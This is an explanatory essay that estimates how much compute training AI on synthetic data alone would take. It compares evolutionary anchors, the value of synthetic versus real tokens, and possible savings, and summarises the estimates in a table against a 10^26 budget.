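Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's estimate of the computation done by animals over the course of evolution. Animals with neurons have existed for about a billion years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 in total, which is 10^15 times a budget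 of 10^26.

Cotra also estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and the age of 32. The two figures fit synthetic-only training quite well. Synthetic training would have to produce a good learner, as evolution did, and the long introduction to our world would then teach it what people learn as they grow up.

Natural selection produced the human brain by keeping small improvements and building on them, rather than by drawing genomes at random. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. That many random draws would be enough to find a particular string of about 100 to 130 bits. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and even if only a thousandth of those matter for the brain, that is far too many to find at random. A training method that also builds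 on partial successes would not necessarily need as much compute as random search.

#### Objections to the estimate

Sempere criticised Cotra's figure for leaving out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Each nematode in the calculation gets about 10,000 operations a second, far less than a simple video game needs. If simulating each nematode's surroundings took a million operations a second, the total would rise to about 10^43 operations.

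*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, 2024) collects the criticisms and their effects. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10^60 operations. Another approach sets an upper limit from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. If living things had used all of it as efficiently as physics allows, they could have performed 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt think the efficiency of a human brain or body is more realistic, which lowers the limit to between 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

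Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate by counting the neurons in insects and other animals. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending mainly on how detailed the simulated neurons are. That comes to about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations over the year.

They also point out that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. Our own existence therefore doesn't show how often evolution produces intelligence, and counting neurons can't settle the question. Intelligence might appear on most planets with life, or on only one in 10^1000. If it appears on one in a million, a developer who copied evolution should expect to repeat it about a million times. That would raise Cotra's figure to 10^47, the top of the range that Ahuja and Schmidt report for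 this objection.

How much the objection matters depends partly on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, which supports the view that intelligence evolves easily. Under other principles, the evidence has to come from the evolutionary record. Intelligent behaviour in octopuses, for example, is useful evidence because people could have existed even if octopuses had not become intelligent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such considerations at least partly answer the objection but don't rule out that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

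Engineers could also be much less wasteful than natural selection, which did not select specifically for intelligence. Much of it went into things like contests between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say we don't know whether the savings would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's figure, those savings would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 operations. A laptop can perform 10^16 operations in a few hours, yet decades of experiments with artificial evolution have produced nothing close to human intelligence. Savings of 25 orders of magnitude therefore seem out of reach for any known method, but savings of 10 are harder to rule out.

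A more basic limit on the comparison is that evolution took place in a physical world, where animals sensed real light, sound and chemicals. Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without human data, but not that it can arise from synthetic data alone. Shulman and Bostrom think a world designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than an imitation of nature. If so, the environment might take little compute to run, but somebody would still have to design it.

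### What a synthetic token is worth

The compute required also depends on how much a model learns from each token. One participant in an online discussion proposed measuring this by asking how many synthetic tokens a model would need to match the ability of a language model trained on 50 trillion tokens of real data. If the answer is more than 50 trillion, the model learns less per synthetic token than per real one.

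Synthetic data could still be useful even if it took that much compute. A model trained on 500 trillion synthetic tokens might do better than one that read the same 50 trillion real tokens ten times. On this view, Go programs needed self-play mainly because there are too few records of human games. The other participant doubted that more human games would have been enough. A transformer trained repeatedly on those games would learn to play like the people in them, and the best of those people were much weaker than AlphaZero.

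The reply was that a network trained on a huge supply of new human games might contain the knowledge of every player. A little further training could then combine that knowledge and make the network superhuman. Nobody can test this because the games don't exist. The relative value of the two kinds of data probably changes as a player improves. A beginner learns more from a master's game than from beginners' games, but a program that already beats every master would learn little from it.

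Experiments with other synthetic data give very different values for it relative to real data. Jiang and colleagues found that each token of procedural data replaced about 140 tokens of web text, but only for the first few million tokens and only in models that then trained on text. Bloem's 20 million random sequences saved about 1 million real ones, so each was worth about a twentieth of a real sequence. If synthetic tokens were worth a twentieth of real ones throughout training, replacing all the text in a run of 10^26 operations would take about 2 × 10^27 operations. A large company might eventually afford that. But if synthetic data stops helping after a certain amount, as it did in several of the language experiments, no amount of compute would be enough.

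One argument in the same discussion was that early humans had no internet to learn from, yet their descendants wrote everything on it. The reply was that this took something like 100,000 years, perhaps because early humans first had to discover general thinking skills that people now learn from their culture. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before farming at fewer than 10 million. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 operations a second per brain, those people would have performed at most about 3 × 10^34 operations in that time. A system might need compute on this scale if it had to rediscover language and science by itself, as Ineffable Intelligence hopes its system will, but not if people could teach it after its training.

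### What could reduce the cost

A developer could start with simple tasks and build up to complex ones. Suppose a skill requires a 60-bit program made of three 20-bit parts. Finding the whole program by random draws would take about 10^18 attempts. Finding each part separately would take about a million, so about three million would be enough if the generator kept each part and could reuse it using little compute. But the generator would have to recognise a useful part before the whole program works. In Shulman and Bostrom's version, engineers would provide a smooth series of increasingly difficult intelligence tests, which would require somebody to know which tests lead towards general intelligence.

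A generator that adapts to the learner can find some of these steps by itself. Cowsik and colleagues' generator produced the number sequences that random sampling never found, using less than 1/300 as many programs as the random sample contained, a gain of at least 8 bits. This is similar to the gain from Grau-Moya and colleagues' better sampler, but an adaptive generator can keep improving. How far such gains extend beyond simple sequences is unknown.

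Better training methods could also reduce the compute needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that improvements in algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would take about 19 years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement in AI and expects faster gains as AI does more of the research. But the sixfold estimate comes from models that learned from human data, and some of the improvements may have no equivalent in synthetic-only training.

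Steady progress of this kind would barely help blind search. A sixfold gain adds about 2.6 bits to the longest program a developer could expect to find. At 2.6 bits a year, reaching the 300,000 bits estimated earlier for the vocabulary would take more than 100,000 years.

### How far present budgets fall short

The table compares several estimates with a budget of 10^26 operations. The rows for random programs include only the operations needed to run each program for 1,000 steps.

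| Route | Operations | Orders of magnitude above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meet a given 100-bit program once | 10^33 | 7 |
| Meet a given 1,000-bit program once | 10^304 | 278 |
| Meet a given 300,000-bit vocabulary once | 10^90,312 | about 90,000 |
| Repeat evolution, by Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 15 |
| Repeat evolution with savings of 5 to 10 orders | 10^31 to 10^36 | 5 to 10 |
| Repeat evolution, by Shulman and Bostrom's range | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | 12 to 25 |

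The figures for random programs are fairly certain, and they rule out any plan that depends on a complex environment turning up by chance. The figures for evolution are a better guide to a method that improves step by step, but they could easily be wrong by ten orders of magnitude in either direction. The largest savings that seem plausible would bring the compute needed within a few orders of magnitude of present compute budgets. If intelligence evolves only very rarely, or if the simulation needs detailed physics, the compute needed would be out of reach for as long as anyone can usefully forecast.

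Nobody has yet trained a model on random-program data or similar sources with close to a present-day compute budget. Bloem's largest network used at most about 3 × 10^19 operations, assuming six operations per parameter per symbol, which is less than a millionth of a present-day budget of 10^26. A run a thousand times larger would still use a small fraction of the compute that goes into a leading language model, and it would show whether performance on unfamiliar tasks keeps improving at that scale.
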